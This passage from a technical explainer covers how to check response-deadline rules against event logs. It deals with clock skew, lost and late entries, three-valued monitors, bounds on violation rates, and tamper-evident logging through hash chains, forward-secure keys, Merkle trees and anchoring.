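| 2 minutes | up to 119.5 s | above 120.5 s | 0.8% |
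| 15 days | up to half a second before the deadline | more than half a second after it | 0.00008% |

Skew of this size is negligible for a 15-day reporting deadline, where a wrong time zone is a much more serious risk, but it may decide most verdicts when the deadline is two seconds. If the deadline is shorter than ε, a log can prove compliance only when the answer has an earlier timestamp than the call. In *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (2022), Ganguly, Xue and colleagues checked programs that swap assets between blockchains and concluded that designers should not choose a deadline comparable to the skew.

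Even a narrow band can matter if many delays fall into it. Suppose 9,700 of 10,000 calls have measured delays of at most 29.5 seconds, 100 are above 30.5 seconds, and 200 are in between, perhaps because staff watch a countdown and pick up at the last moment. The company then answered between 97% and 99% of calls in time, so nobody can tell whether it met a 98% target.

An ordinary monitor can apply the d ± ε rule by checking two formulas:

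□∀c.(call(c) → ◇[0,29.5s] answer(c))

□∀c.(call(c) → (◆[0,0.5s] answer(c) ∨ ◇[0,30.5s] answer(c)))

A call that satisfies the stricter formula was in time, and a call that violates the looser one was late. If a call violates only the stricter formula, the verdict is unknown. The ◆ part allows for an answer timestamped slightly before its call.

This approach does not work for every formula. In *On Real-Time Monitoring with Imprecise Timestamps*, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2014) warn that monitors built for exact timestamps are not guaranteed to be correct when clocks are imprecise. They also identify classes of formulas for which existing monitors still lead to correct conclusions.

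### Events in the wrong order

Skew can also reverse the apparent order of events, which could explain why the log showed answer(c4) one second before call(c4). Tekken Valapil, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers*, note that a message may have a later timestamp when it is sent than when it is received.

For a single response, this matters only if the response comes almost at once, as a recorded greeting might. A person who picks up after 20 seconds clearly did so after the call arrived. Formulas that combine several conditions are more sensitive. In an example by Ganguly and colleagues, *a* must stay true until *b* happens, and *b* must happen within 6 time units. With a skew of 2, the same log is compatible with two histories, and *b* happens in time in both. In one, *b* happens at time 4 and *a* stops being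 true at 5, so the formula is true. In the other, *a* stops being true at 4 and *b* happens at 5, so the formula is false.

Nested deadlines cause another difficulty. Suppose that staff must answer a call within 30 seconds and instruct the car within 30 seconds of answering:

□∀c.(call(c) → ◇[0,30s] (answer(c) ∧ ◇[0,30s] instruct(c))).

The exchange records the call at second 0 and the instruction at second 60.4, while the workstation records the answer at second 30.2. The clocks may differ by up to 0.5 seconds, so the answer may have come at 29.9 on the exchange's clock, which meets the first deadline, or at 30.5, which meets the second. A monitor that checks each deadline separately returns "unknown" for both and misses the violation. The correct verdict is "violated", because the whole process took 60.4 seconds on the exchange's clock and the rule allows 60, so no single answer time meets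 both deadlines.

Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, limit their guarantees to avoid cases where the order of steps is uncertain. Their method covers chains of steps on different machines, but not when the steps are closer together than the bound on clock skew.

Messages between machines can show which of two events came first. In an example by Tekken Valapil and colleagues, one process uses a shared resource until time 50 and another starts using it at 55. If the clock skew can exceed 5, they may have used it simultaneously. But if the first process sent a message at 51 and the second received it at 54, their uses cannot have overlapped, however large the skew.

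The same paper uses *hybrid logical clocks*, which build this knowledge into the timestamps. Each machine stamps an event with the highest clock reading it knows of, either its own or one received with a message, and a counter breaks ties. If the exchange sends such a timestamp with each call, the workstation's answer always gets a later one. The timestamps still don't establish the elapsed time, so they would not show whether the answer to c5 took 29.6 seconds or 30.1.

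### Monitors that allow for skew

For more complicated formulas, a monitor has to consider every history that the clocks allow. In *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, Koll and Abbas (2026) reject measuring "within 5 seconds" on any single machine's clock, because the engineer who wrote the formula meant real time. Their monitor instead considers all *retimings*, the possible corrections that keep each clock within ε of a reference clock.

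They count a formula as true if at least one retiming makes it true. Under this definition, a measured delay of 30.8 seconds would satisfy the 30-second rule, since the actual delay may have been 29.8. That is too lenient for an audit. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition with three verdicts: satisfied if the formula is true under every retiming, violated if it is false under every retiming, and unknown otherwise.

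When a formula joins two timed conditions with "and", the same retiming must satisfy both, as in the example with the instruction to the car. Keeping track of all retimings can take too much time and memory, so Koll and Abbas exclude most such formulas. They also exclude formulas that put an "eventually" inside an "always", so their monitor can't check the whole 30-second rule, though it could evaluate the part inside the brackets at each moment. In their experiments, an approximate version of the monitor worked with up to 50 machines.

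Henry and colleagues replace each timestamp t with the interval from t − ε to t + ε. They express the property as a *timed automaton*, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks, and their algorithm tracks every state the automaton could be in. The algorithm evaluates the log only up to a safe point, which it finds by taking the latest timestamp received from each machine, choosing the earliest of these and subtracting ε. No machine can still send an entry from before that point, provided each machine's messages arrive in order and none get lost.

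The algorithm is sound, but it is complete only for runs that would still have a clear verdict if every event could shift by up to 2ε. For ε = 0.5 seconds, this includes a call that staff actually answered within 28 seconds, because the measured delay would be at most 29 seconds, which means an actual delay of at most 30. The paper proves these guarantees but reports no implementation or tests.

Exact methods use an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and numerical conditions. Ganguly and colleagues encode the log, the bound on skew and the MTL formula as such conditions. The solver looks for a possible history that satisfies the formula and for one that violates it. If it finds both, the log is not enough to determine whether the formula held. The method is sound and complete, but its running time grew exponentially with ε in their tests. Tekken Valapil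 and colleagues show that this is partly unavoidable because, for arbitrary monitored conditions, no monitor can be both accurate and efficient without interrupting the system unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues give up some precision for speed. Their monitor divides the log into segments and lists the possible sequences of values in each. It then combines these lists without checking that one retiming could produce the whole combination, so it includes some histories that could not have happened. These extra histories never make a firm verdict wrong, but they make "unknown" more common.

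The approximate monitor was 2,320 to 397,000 times faster than an exact one across six formulas on randomly generated logs, excluding cases where the exact monitor timed out. Two of the formulas were bounded response properties. The table shows the share of cases in which the exact monitor reached a firm verdict and the approximate one did not.

| Response required in less than | Satisfied cases left unknown | Violated cases left unknown |
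|---|---|---|
| 1 time unit | 7% | 68.9% |
| 2 time units | 12.3% | 75.2% |

The approximate monitor thus misses mostly violations, the cases an auditor is looking for. It can combine possible times that can't all be correct, so an on-time response can seem possible when there was none. Some of the tests used a skew of 8 time units, several times the deadline, so the monitor would probably miss far fewer violations of a 30-second rule with half a second of skew.

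The researchers also tried the approximate monitor as a filter, with the exact monitor checking only the logs it left undecided. The combination gives the same verdicts as the exact monitor alone, but they estimate it is only 1.27 times faster, because the 32.9% of logs left undecided accounted for 78.6% of the exact monitor's running time.

### Is the bound on skew correct?

All these guarantees depend on ε, the assumed bound on clock skew. Koll and Abbas assume that the system's designer knows ε, while Ganguly and colleagues assume that it is constant and available to the monitor. Henry and colleagues list the bound among the main practical constraints of their method. If the real skew exceeds ε, a monitor can report a firm verdict that is wrong.

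An auditor can reduce this dependence by reporting how much skew each verdict can tolerate. The verdict on c1 holds for any skew up to 9 seconds, and the verdict on c2 for any skew below 12 seconds. c5 can be called compliant only if the skew is at most 0.4 seconds. Whether the clocks agreed to within 0.1 seconds or only to within 2 seconds therefore matters for c5 but not for c1 or c2.

The log itself can also contradict the assumed bound, because no message arrives before its sender sends it. Suppose that the exchange and the workstation exchanged two messages while c5 was waiting:

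| Message | Sent, by the sender's clock | Received, by the recipient's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange to workstation | 09:10:20.0 | 09:10:19.2 |
| Workstation to exchange | 09:10:21.0 | 09:10:22.3 |

The message to the workstation shows that the workstation's clock was at least 0.8 seconds behind the exchange's, and the reply shows that it was at most 1.3 seconds behind. The assumption that ε = 0.5 seconds was wrong, but the auditor can now correct the answer's timestamp. If the skew stayed within this range until the answer, the actual delay for c5 was between 30.4 and 30.9 seconds, so the company answered late.

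Many machines synchronise their clocks using the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which compares a machine's clock with a time server's by exchanging messages. NTP software can log the estimated error at each comparison. An auditor can use these logs to see how far each clock was from the server's, when a machine couldn't reach the server, and whether the software suddenly moved a clock forwards or backwards during a call.

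The records do not prove a bound on the clock error between comparisons with the server. They also do not show that the server's time was correct, though an error in it largely cancels out if both machines use the same server. Because the machine writes its own records, they offer little protection against someone who falsifies its timestamps.

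## Missing and late log entries

A monitor normally treats an event missing from the log as one that did not happen. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, call this a critical assumption of standard runtime verification. In one of their examples, a robot inspecting a nuclear site must not abandon its mission unless it detects gamma radiation. If the robot turns back and the log has no radiation reading, a standard monitor reports a violation, even if the sensor was broken.

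For a bounded response property, the effect of a lost entry depends on which event it recorded. The table shows what the program that keeps a table of open calls would report if one entry were missing from the example log.

| Log | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | satisfied | violated |
| Without call(c2) | satisfied | no verdict |
| Without answer(c1) | violated (wrong) | violated |

If the trigger for c2 is lost, the monitor misses the violation because it never starts a clock for c2. A lost response to c1 makes the monitor report a false violation, because c1 seems to have had no answer. Google's logs contain 66 million login sessions without a recorded end, so lost responses could cause many false violations.

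The only sign of the lost call is an answer at 09:00:52 to a call that is not in the log. If staff had never answered c2, there would be no sign at all, so the worst violations, calls that are never answered, can go completely undetected. A company has good reason to repair a system that loses answers, because it is blamed for the missing answers, but less reason to repair one that loses calls.

*Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*, by Taleb, Khoury and Hallé, lists several ordinary reasons why entries go missing: hardware faults, broken network links, programmers who give a message the wrong severity level, and systems that deliberately drop entries when they are busy. In one such system, a program may send only a fixed number of events in each interval and replaces the rest with a marker, which at least shows where events are missing.

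A late entry causes the same problem until it arrives. If answer(c1) reaches an online monitor only at 09:01:05, and the monitor treats any action without an entry as not having happened, it raises an alarm just after 09:00:30 and has to withdraw it later.

### Gaps that later entries can close

Basin and colleagues designed their freeze-quantifier monitor for entries that arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all. It keeps an explicit record of its *knowledge gaps*, the stretches of time about which it has no information. At the start there is a single gap, from time 0 onwards. The monitor then changes its record in three ways:

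1. When an entry arrives, the monitor splits the gap that contains the entry's timestamp into the part before, a new time point and the part after.
2. It fills in the data for the new time point, such as call(c2).
3. It deletes a gap once it knows that no entry from that stretch can still arrive.

Sequence numbers make the third step possible. Each part of the system numbers its messages, so a monitor that has received messages 3 and 4 can rule out a missing message between them. Suppose the telephone system numbers the five entries of the example log from 1 to 5, and the network delays entry 2. Times are in seconds after 09:00:00.

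| Entry that arrives | Remaining gaps | New verdict on a call |
|---|---|---|
| 1: call(c1) at 0 | after 0 | – |
| 3: answer(c1) at 21 | between 0 and 21; after 21 | c1 satisfied |
| 4: answer(c2) at 52 | between 0 and 21; after 52 | – |
| 2: call(c2) at 10 | after 52 | c2 violated |
| 5: call(c3) at 90 | after 90 | – |

The monitor reaches its verdict on c1 while the log still has a gap, because a timely answer is enough whatever else happened. For c2, it must rule out any answer between seconds 10 and 40. It can do this because entries 2, 3 and 4 are numbered consecutively, so no entry between them is missing.

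The monitor uses three truth values: true, false and unknown. "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown. "Not" leaves unknown unchanged. These operators return true or false only when the unknown parts could not change the result, so replacing an unknown with true or false never reverses it. Basin and colleagues prove that the same holds for whole formulas, including those with time limits. A verdict of true or false therefore stays valid however many late entries arrive, provided that the entries are accurate.

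A supervisor who wants to help callers while they wait may still prefer the hasty monitor, because on a slow network the cautious one might not report an unanswered call until long after someone could have answered it. A company can run both, using the hasty monitor for warnings and the cautious one for its records.

### What sequence numbers prove

A missing number shows that an entry is missing, and the neighbouring entries show roughly when the system wrote it. Taleb and colleagues point out that the missing number does not show what the entry was. The simplest remedy is often to request the entry again. Ferrando and Malvone propose a more general version of this idea, in which a monitor can change which information it receives.

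If the entry is gone for good, its number can still be useful. Suppose the log has lost entry 3, the answer to c1. Entries 2 and 4 show that exactly one entry is missing, with a timestamp between seconds 10 and 52. It might have been a timely answer to c1 or c2, so the verdict on each call is unknown. But if an entry records only one event, it cannot have answered both. At least one of the two calls therefore did not get a timely answer, and the company broke the rule that every call must get one.

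The three-valued monitor does not draw this conclusion, because it combines two unknown values into another unknown value. Basin and colleagues accept this kind of limitation, because no program can avoid it entirely for all of MTL. Their example is a formula that requires *p* to be true at every time point and also to become false eventually. The formula cannot be satisfied, but their monitor returns "unknown" until it sees *p* become false.

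Numbers leave three other weaknesses:

- They cannot reveal the loss of the last entries. If a log stops at entry 5, there may or may not have been an entry 6. Numbered heartbeats limit this uncertainty to the time since the last one.
- They cover only what the system numbered. If the software discards an event before giving it a number, the series looks complete.
- Each source has its own series. If the exchange logs calls and a workstation logs answers, an unbroken series from the exchange does not rule out a missing answer.

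The last point is a problem for the three-valued monitor because it treats a gap as a gap for every kind of event. An unbroken series of entries from the workstation would prove that nobody answered c2 in time. But as long as an entry from the exchange might be missing from the same period, the monitor keeps the gap open and its verdict stays inconclusive.

Someone who alters the log on purpose can also renumber it, which is a separate problem.

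### A gap across the deadline

Suppose now that the log has no information from 09:00:22 to 09:00:40. None of the example's five entries falls in that period, so all five are still in the log. The answer to c1 came at 09:00:21, so c1 is still satisfied.

The verdict on c2 is unknown, even though the log contains an answer at 09:00:52, 12 seconds after the deadline. The rule requires some answer within 30 seconds, and an earlier one could have fallen into the gap. A member of staff might have picked up at 09:00:35, put the caller on hold and passed the call to a colleague, who picked up at 09:00:52. The monitor finds no answer at seconds 10 and 21, ignores the one at second 52 as too late, and has no information about seconds 22 to 40. It therefore evaluates "false or unknown", which is unknown.

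The verdict becomes "violated" if we assume that each call has at most one answer, because the gap then cannot contain an answer besides the one at 09:00:52. Whether this assumption is correct depends on how the telephone system handles transfers and on whether the event mapping turns every pick-up into an answer or only the first. An auditor who relies on this assumption should state it with the verdict.

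The assumption would be unnecessary if the log entry for each first pick-up included the time the call arrived. Then answer(c2) would prove the 42-second delay by itself, even if call(c2) were missing. This would not help with calls that nobody answered.

Some calls may also have no entries in the log because of the gap. A call that arrived at 09:00:25 and was answered at 09:01:10 would still have its answer in the log, but a call that arrived at 09:00:25 and was never answered would have no entry at all.

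### Speed

Basin and colleagues built a prototype that can keep up with hundreds of events a second. One of their test rules, a bounded response property from banking, requires a report within three seconds of any transaction over $2,000. On a desktop computer, the prototype took about one second to check a minute-long log of about 6,000 events when the entries arrived in order, and 3.5 seconds when random delays with a standard deviation of ten seconds shuffled them.

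That is ample for an emergency line, but the running time grew faster than the event rate because the monitor has to track more data values. MonPoly was up to a thousand times faster on the rules that both tools accept. However, it requires all entries in order, and the researchers had optimised it but not the prototype.

In these main experiments every message eventually arrived, so the figures measure the overhead from out-of-order messages, not from permanently lost ones. The prototype would probably use more memory if messages were lost permanently, because it can discard part of its working data only once that part has a definite value.

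### Other approaches to incomplete logs

Some researchers start from a description of how entries get lost. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) uses the rule that a program must not change a list and then continue reading it. A monitor might receive "start reading", two unidentified events, "change the list" and "read the next item". The last two events break the rule, whatever the unidentified ones were.

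Their monitor tracks every state the program could be in and reports a violation only if all of them are violations. It therefore never raises a false alarm, and no other monitor with this guarantee and the same information can detect more violations. It still misses some violations. For example, if the unidentified events include every change to the list, the monitor cannot establish that the program broke the rule. The method also covers only rules about order, so an engineer would have to convert the 30-second limit to a count of clock ticks.

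Auditors can instead split the work between a program and people. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) present an algorithm that checks as much of a policy as the log allows and outputs the rest as a *residual policy*. When more information arrives, the algorithm checks the residual policy in the same way. They prove that any extension of the log satisfies the residual policy exactly when it satisfies the original one.

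Garg and colleagues give the example of an administrator who must answer people's requests for their own records as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Suppose the log shows a message to the person on day 20. The program can confirm the date and the sender's role, but a human reader has to decide whether the message contained the records and whether an earlier reply was feasible. For 84 clauses of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, they estimate that a program could settle every detail in 17 and at least 80% of the details in another 24. The other 43 would need more human judgement.

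Basin and colleagues criticise this approach for handling gaps in only a limited way. They say it cannot treat one kind of event as unknown only during certain periods, which the gap in the emergency-line log would require.

*Abduction* means looking for assumptions that would explain what somebody observed. Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016), in *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, use it to compare a log with a model of the permitted process. They distinguish three results:

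- **Strong compliance:** the log shows a complete, permitted process.
- **Conditional compliance:** the log fits the model if certain missing events took place.
- **Non-compliance:** no assumptions about missing events can make the log fit.

In their example, an Italian office issues residence permits. A log that shows a person's arrival, an identity certificate and the permit is conditionally compliant, assuming that the person also presented the certificate. A log that shows the same person following two mutually exclusive procedures is non-compliant.

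With the gap in the emergency-line log, c2 would be conditionally compliant, assuming somebody first answered it between 09:00:22 and 09:00:40. This is more useful than "unknown" because an auditor then knows what to look for, perhaps in the call recordings. *Compliance in Business Processes with Incomplete Information and Time Constraints* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2018) later extended the framework to time limits.

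The result depends heavily on whether the analyst labels each activity as always, never or possibly logged. A missing answer is a violation if answers are labelled as always logged, but conditional compliance if they are labelled as possibly logged. A company that chose "possibly logged" for its answers could never be found non-compliant merely because an answer was missing.

Taleb and colleagues go further by running the monitor on every complete log consistent with the damaged one and calculating the share that leads to each verdict. If a single lost entry could have been any of four events, and only one of these would be a timely answer to c2, "satisfied" would get a share of 25%. The method counts all four possibilities equally, however rare some are in practice, so this share is not the probability that staff answered in time.

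| Approach | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin and colleagues | Received entries are true, and their numbers show which gaps are closed | Firm verdicts never change | Yes |
| Kushwaha and colleagues | The ways in which entries get lost are known | No false violations, and as few missed ones as possible | No |
| Garg and colleagues | People can settle what the log cannot | The residual policy is equivalent to the original | Yes |
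| Chesani and colleagues | A process model, with a label for how reliably each activity is logged | A list of the assumptions that compliance needs | In the 2018 version |
| Taleb and colleagues | A model of how the log was damaged | Every possible verdict, with its share | No |

### Nokia's phone data

MonPoly's first large case study had to combine logs from several sources. Basin and colleagues mention in their description of the tool that Nokia collected data from volunteers' phones, including locations and details of calls and text messages. The volunteers could view and delete their data, which the company copied between three databases. A year of logs contained 220 million entries, according to Klaedtke's lecture slides, *Monitoring Security Policies*.

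Two of the policies were response deadlines. When somebody deleted data from the second database, the same data had to disappear from the third within 60 seconds. Data that entered the first database had to reach the second, or be deleted from the first, within 30 hours.

The databases and scripts wrote separate logs, and entries with the same timestamp had no definite order. If two logs each have one entry in each of the same 20 seconds, they can be merged in 2²⁰ ways, about a million, and some orders might satisfy a policy while others violate it. Checking every order is intractable in general, even for simple rules without time limits.

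The researchers therefore merged all entries with the same timestamp into one time point and wrote policies that do not depend on the order within it. The 60-second rule became

□∀u.∀d.(delete(u,db2,d) → ◆[0,1s) ◇[0,60s) ∃u′.delete(u′,db3,d)).

Here u and u′ are users and d is the data. The formula looks back by less than a second and then looks ahead, so a deletion from the third database counts even if the log lists it just before the other deletion. Klaedtke reports that for policies of this kind, checking the merged log gives the correct verdict for every possible order. No program can decide for every formula whether it depends on the order, but the formula's structure is often enough to tell.

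MonPoly took 17 minutes to check the easiest policy and an hour to check the hardest. It found attempts at unauthorised actions, bugs in the scripts that moved data, and violations from testing and debugging. The slides give no counts, so they do not show how many deletions missed the 60-second deadline.

Merging by timestamp settles disagreements about the order of events, but not about whether an event happened. Klaedtke lists missing and contradictory observations among the open challenges. Suppose the exchange recorded an answer to call c6 after 25 seconds, but the workstation's unbroken series of entries contains no such answer. Then c6 is satisfied if one source is enough, and violated if both must agree. Taleb and colleagues describe a more cautious model by Basin and others, in which each event at each time point is true, false or "?". Marking the disputed answer with "?" makes the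 verdict unknown, which seems right until someone finds out which machine was wrong. A company should choose its rule before it sees the verdicts.

### How often the verdict is unknown

Cautious monitors may return "unknown" too often to be usable. How serious this problem is depends on the deadline and on how the entries were lost.

When a rule has a short deadline, one long gap in the log leaves few recorded calls undecided. A recorded timely answer settles a call even if other entries are missing, so a gap can leave a recorded call undecided only if that call was still waiting when the gap began. On a line with 10,000 calls a month, about 14 arrive in an hour, and only about one in nine hour-long gaps would begin within 30 seconds after a call. The 14 calls that might be missing from the log entirely are a much bigger problem than the undecided ones.

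With a 15-day reporting deadline, the same missing hour could leave many more verdicts open. It would affect every incident the company had not yet reported when the gap began, unless the log contains a timely report after the gap.

Scattered losses are worse, and they mainly obscure violations. Suppose a telephone system writes one numbered entry a second and loses 1% of them at random. The verdict on a call answered in time becomes unknown only if the entry recording the answer is lost, which happens in 1% of cases. The verdict on a late call becomes unknown if any of the roughly 30 entries from its waiting time is lost, since that entry might have been the answer. This happens with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The objection is therefore largely wrong about calls that staff answered in time, but it has some force for late calls, which matter most to an auditor.

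Numbering answers in their own series removes most of the difficulty, because losing other entries then no longer suggests that an answer may be missing. On a line with one answer every four minutes, a late call's verdict is usually unknown only if the log could have lost the last answer before the 30-second window or the first one after it, since that answer might have fallen inside the window. The share of late calls with an unknown verdict then falls to about 2%. To achieve this, the monitor has to track gaps separately for each kind of event.

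### Bounds on the violation rate

Even with many unknown verdicts, a log can still limit how often the company broke the rule. Let *n* be the number of recorded triggers, *b* the number of proven violations, *u* the number of unknown verdicts and *m* the number of missing entries that might have been triggers. The violation rate is lowest if every unknown case was in time and every missing entry was a trigger with a timely response. It is highest if all of them were violations. So

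*b* / (*n* + *m*) ≤ violation rate ≤ (*b* + *u* + *m*) / (*n* + *m*).

Suppose a log has 10,000 calls, of which 9,720 were in time, 250 were late and 30 are unknown. Gaps in the numbering show that 100 entries are missing. If calls are also numbered separately, those numbers might show that only 10 of the missing entries were calls.

| Numbering | Missing entries that might be calls | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
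|---|---|---|---|
| One series for all entries | 100 | 2.48% | 3.76% |
| Separate series for calls | 10 | 2.50% | 2.90% |

Both kinds of numbering show that the company met a target of answering 96% of calls in time and missed one of 98%. It also met a target of 97%, which separate numbering proves but a single series leaves open. An ordinary monitor would have counted the 30 unknown calls as late and reported that 2.8% of calls were late, without indicating that the true figure might be higher or lower.

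Without any numbering, *m* could be any size, and the log sets no useful limits on the rate. The 250 proven violations remain proven.

The bounds hold whether or not entries are lost at random. Leaving out the unknown and missing calls gives 250 of 9,970, or 2.51%, which is a fair estimate only if the losses are random. Systems that drop entries under load lose them when the line is busiest, which is also when callers are likely to wait longest.

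Bounds on a monthly violation rate, like a monthly percentage target, can still conceal many late responses on a single night. Suppose the log lost all 31 calls from the night of a power cut, and staff answered the month's other 9,969 calls in time. The violation rate is then between 0% and 0.31% for the month, but between 0% and 100% for that night.

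## Tampered logs

People can also change a log on purpose. Accidental losses leave gaps in the sequence numbers, but someone who deletes entries deliberately will choose the ones that matter and can renumber the rest to hide the gaps. Each change below falsifies the monitor's input for one call in the example log.

| Change | What the monitor reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Move answer(c2) from 09:00:52 to 09:00:38 | c2 satisfied, after 28 seconds | Staff answered after 42 seconds |
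| Delete call(c2) | Nothing about c2 | Staff answered after 42 seconds |
| Insert answer(c3) at 09:01:45 | c3 satisfied, after 15 seconds | Nobody had answered c3 when the log ended |
| Cut the log at 09:00:39 | c2 unknown, one second before its deadline | Staff answered after 42 seconds |
| Record the arrival of c2 as 09:00:25 | c2 satisfied, after 27 seconds | The call arrived at 09:00:10 |

The correct verdict on the rule for all calls is "violated", because staff answered c2 late. Every change except the invented answer to c3 changes the verdict to "unknown", the best a company can get on this rule from a finite log. If a forger moves the answer to c2 and invents one for c3, the log shows that staff answered all three calls in time. Deleting call(c2) leaves an answer without a call, so a careful forger would delete the answer too.

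Unlike the other changes, the false arrival time is wrong from the moment the telephone exchange logs it, so nobody has to alter an existing entry. This can happen without bad intent. If the exchange plays a 15-second recorded menu and logs a call only when the menu ends, every call in the log appears to have arrived 15 seconds later than it did.

### Hash chains

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, its *hash*. Changing one character of the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each hash also covers the one before it:

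hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the log's i-th entry, H is the hash function and hᵢ is the hash stored with the entry. If somebody changes the time of answer(c2), entry 4, to 09:00:38, the stored h₄ no longer matches the entry. Such a log is *tamper-evident*, meaning that people can still change it but others can detect the change. The authorisation service for AI agents in *aiAuthZ* (2026) includes a sequence number in each hash. When it checks the chain, it reports whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong predecessor or an altered entry.

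Anybody who can rewrite the log can also recompute the hashes. After moving answer(c2), a forger only has to replace h₄ and h₅ to make the chain valid again. A hash chain alone therefore detects accidents and clumsy changes, but not a rewrite by the company that runs the log.

Changes at the end of a log are easier still. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a security layer for AI agents that design genomes, points out that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Cutting the log at 09:00:39 therefore cannot be detected unless someone has kept the last hash and the number of entries elsewhere. Adding answer(c3) is just as hard to detect, because it comes after the last entry and looks like any other new one. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, each entry stores only the hash of its predecessor, so no hash covers the last entry, which holds the final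 verdict on an agent's run and is therefore the one a forger would most want to change.

### Keys that the machine erases

A chain is harder to forge if computing it requires a secret key, but an intruder who takes over the logging machine also gets the key. *Forward integrity* limits the damage by making the key useless for older entries. Bellare and Yee (2003), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, worked out methods of this kind and applied them to access logs on machines that attackers may break into. A simple version works as follows:

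1. The logging machine and an outside verifier start with the same secret key, K₁.
2. For entry i, the machine computes a *tag*, a kind of hash that depends on both the entry and the key Kᵢ.
3. The machine computes the next key, Kᵢ₊₁, with a function that nobody can run backwards, and erases Kᵢ.
4. The verifier later recomputes all the keys from K₁ and checks every tag.

An intruder who breaks in at 09:02:00 finds only K₆, the key for the next entry. Moving answer(c2) would require a new tag made with K₄, which no longer exists on the machine. If the intruder deleted call(c2), the later tags would not match the keys for their new positions. But the intruder can still remove entries from the end of the log, because the remaining tags stay valid, and can add a false answer(c3) using K₆. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) states the same limit for its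 method, which protects entries made before the break-in but not later ones.

The boundary matters for deadlines because the entry that shows whether a deadline was met may not exist yet when an intruder takes over. An intruder who takes over at 09:00:45 can backdate the answer to c2 to 09:00:38 without changing any older entry, since the last one is from 09:00:21. Regular heartbeats would prevent this because the machine would already have sealed an entry at 09:00:40, so an answer dated 09:00:38 would appear out of order.

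Forward integrity protects a log against intruders but not against its owner, because a company that controls the machine from the start can keep a copy of K₁ and produce valid tags for any history.

### Tree logs

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, do not trust the logger at all. It has to sign a fingerprint of the whole log after each new entry and prove to outside auditors that it has kept to its earlier versions. The fingerprint is the *root* of a tree of hashes. Let Lᵢ be the hash of entry i alone. For the five entries of the example log, and leaving out the tree's empty places, the logger computes

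A = H(L₁, L₂), B = H(L₃, L₄) and root₅ = H(H(A, B), L₅).

An *inclusion proof* shows that a given entry is at a given position in the log. To prove that call(c2) is entry 2, the logger sends the entry together with L₁, B and L₅. The auditor computes L₂ from the entry, then A, then H(A, B), and finally the root. If the result equals the root the logger signed, call(c2) was in the log. The proof contains about one hash per level of the tree, so it stays short even for a huge log. For 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

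A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log only adds entries to an older one. Suppose an auditor received root₃ = H(A, L₃), the root after entry 3. The logger now sends A, L₃, L₄ and L₅, and the auditor computes both the old and new roots from these four hashes. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both versions. A logger that had since deleted call(c2) could not find four hashes that produce both roots.

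Inclusion proofs can also establish that a response is missing, which is usually what an auditor of deadlines needs. Proofs for the consecutive entries 2, 3 and 4 show call(c2) at 09:00:10, answer(c1) at 09:00:21 and answer(c2) at 09:00:52. If the log is in chronological order, it contains no earlier answer to c2 after the call. These three entries are enough to prove the violation, so the rest of the log can stay confidential.

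The method detects tampering only if someone audits the log, and a logger that can predict which entries nobody will audit can falsify them undetected. The logger might also show one version of the log to the DMV and another to a dispatch centre, each with valid proofs. Auditors can discover this by comparing the roots they received, and Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is honest. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, which is fast enough for a telephone line.

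### How often to anchor

A signed root held by an auditor is an *anchor*, a fingerprint of the log deposited with an outside party at a known time. The last hash of a chain can also be an anchor. The outside party might also be a regulator, a public blockchain or a *time-stamping authority*, a service that adds the current time to a hash and signs both. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that an append-only log run by the company itself is not enough, because others still have to trust the company.

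An anchor proves that an entry existed by a certain time, but not that the entry was new. Anchors therefore help more with responses than with triggers. If a company had its incident report time-stamped on day 14, it cannot have written the report on day 20. But if a company learned of an incident on 1 March and logged it on 10 March as if it had just found out, the false trigger would still get a valid timestamp.

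Entries newer than the last anchor have no protection, so the interval between anchors must suit the deadline. Let s be the time of a trigger, d the bound and g the longest gap between anchors. Suppose the response comes late, at time r, and the company wants to disguise this:

1. To make the response look timely, the company must enter it with a timestamp no later than s + d.
2. If the company has made an anchor between s + d and r, that anchor covers a log without the response. An entry that appears afterwards with an earlier timestamp contradicts the anchor.
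3. The first anchor after s + d comes at most g later. The disguise therefore works only for responses that come before s + d + g.

An anchored log that shows a response within d therefore proves only that the response came within d + g. This assumes that the auditor rejects any entry whose timestamp is older than the previous anchor. The auditor may then also reject entries delayed by a slow network, so those need another explanation.

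Deleting the trigger is the other way to hide a late response. A company usually learns that a response is late only when the deadline passes, at s + d. If g is no longer than d, an anchor already covers the trigger by then. If g is longer, some triggers are still unprotected. The last column of the table assumes that triggers arrive evenly over time.

| Deadline | Time between anchors | Longest delay that can pass as timely | Triggers still unprotected at their deadline |
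|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | none |
| 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 95% |
| 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 80% |
| 15 days | 1 day | 16 days | none |

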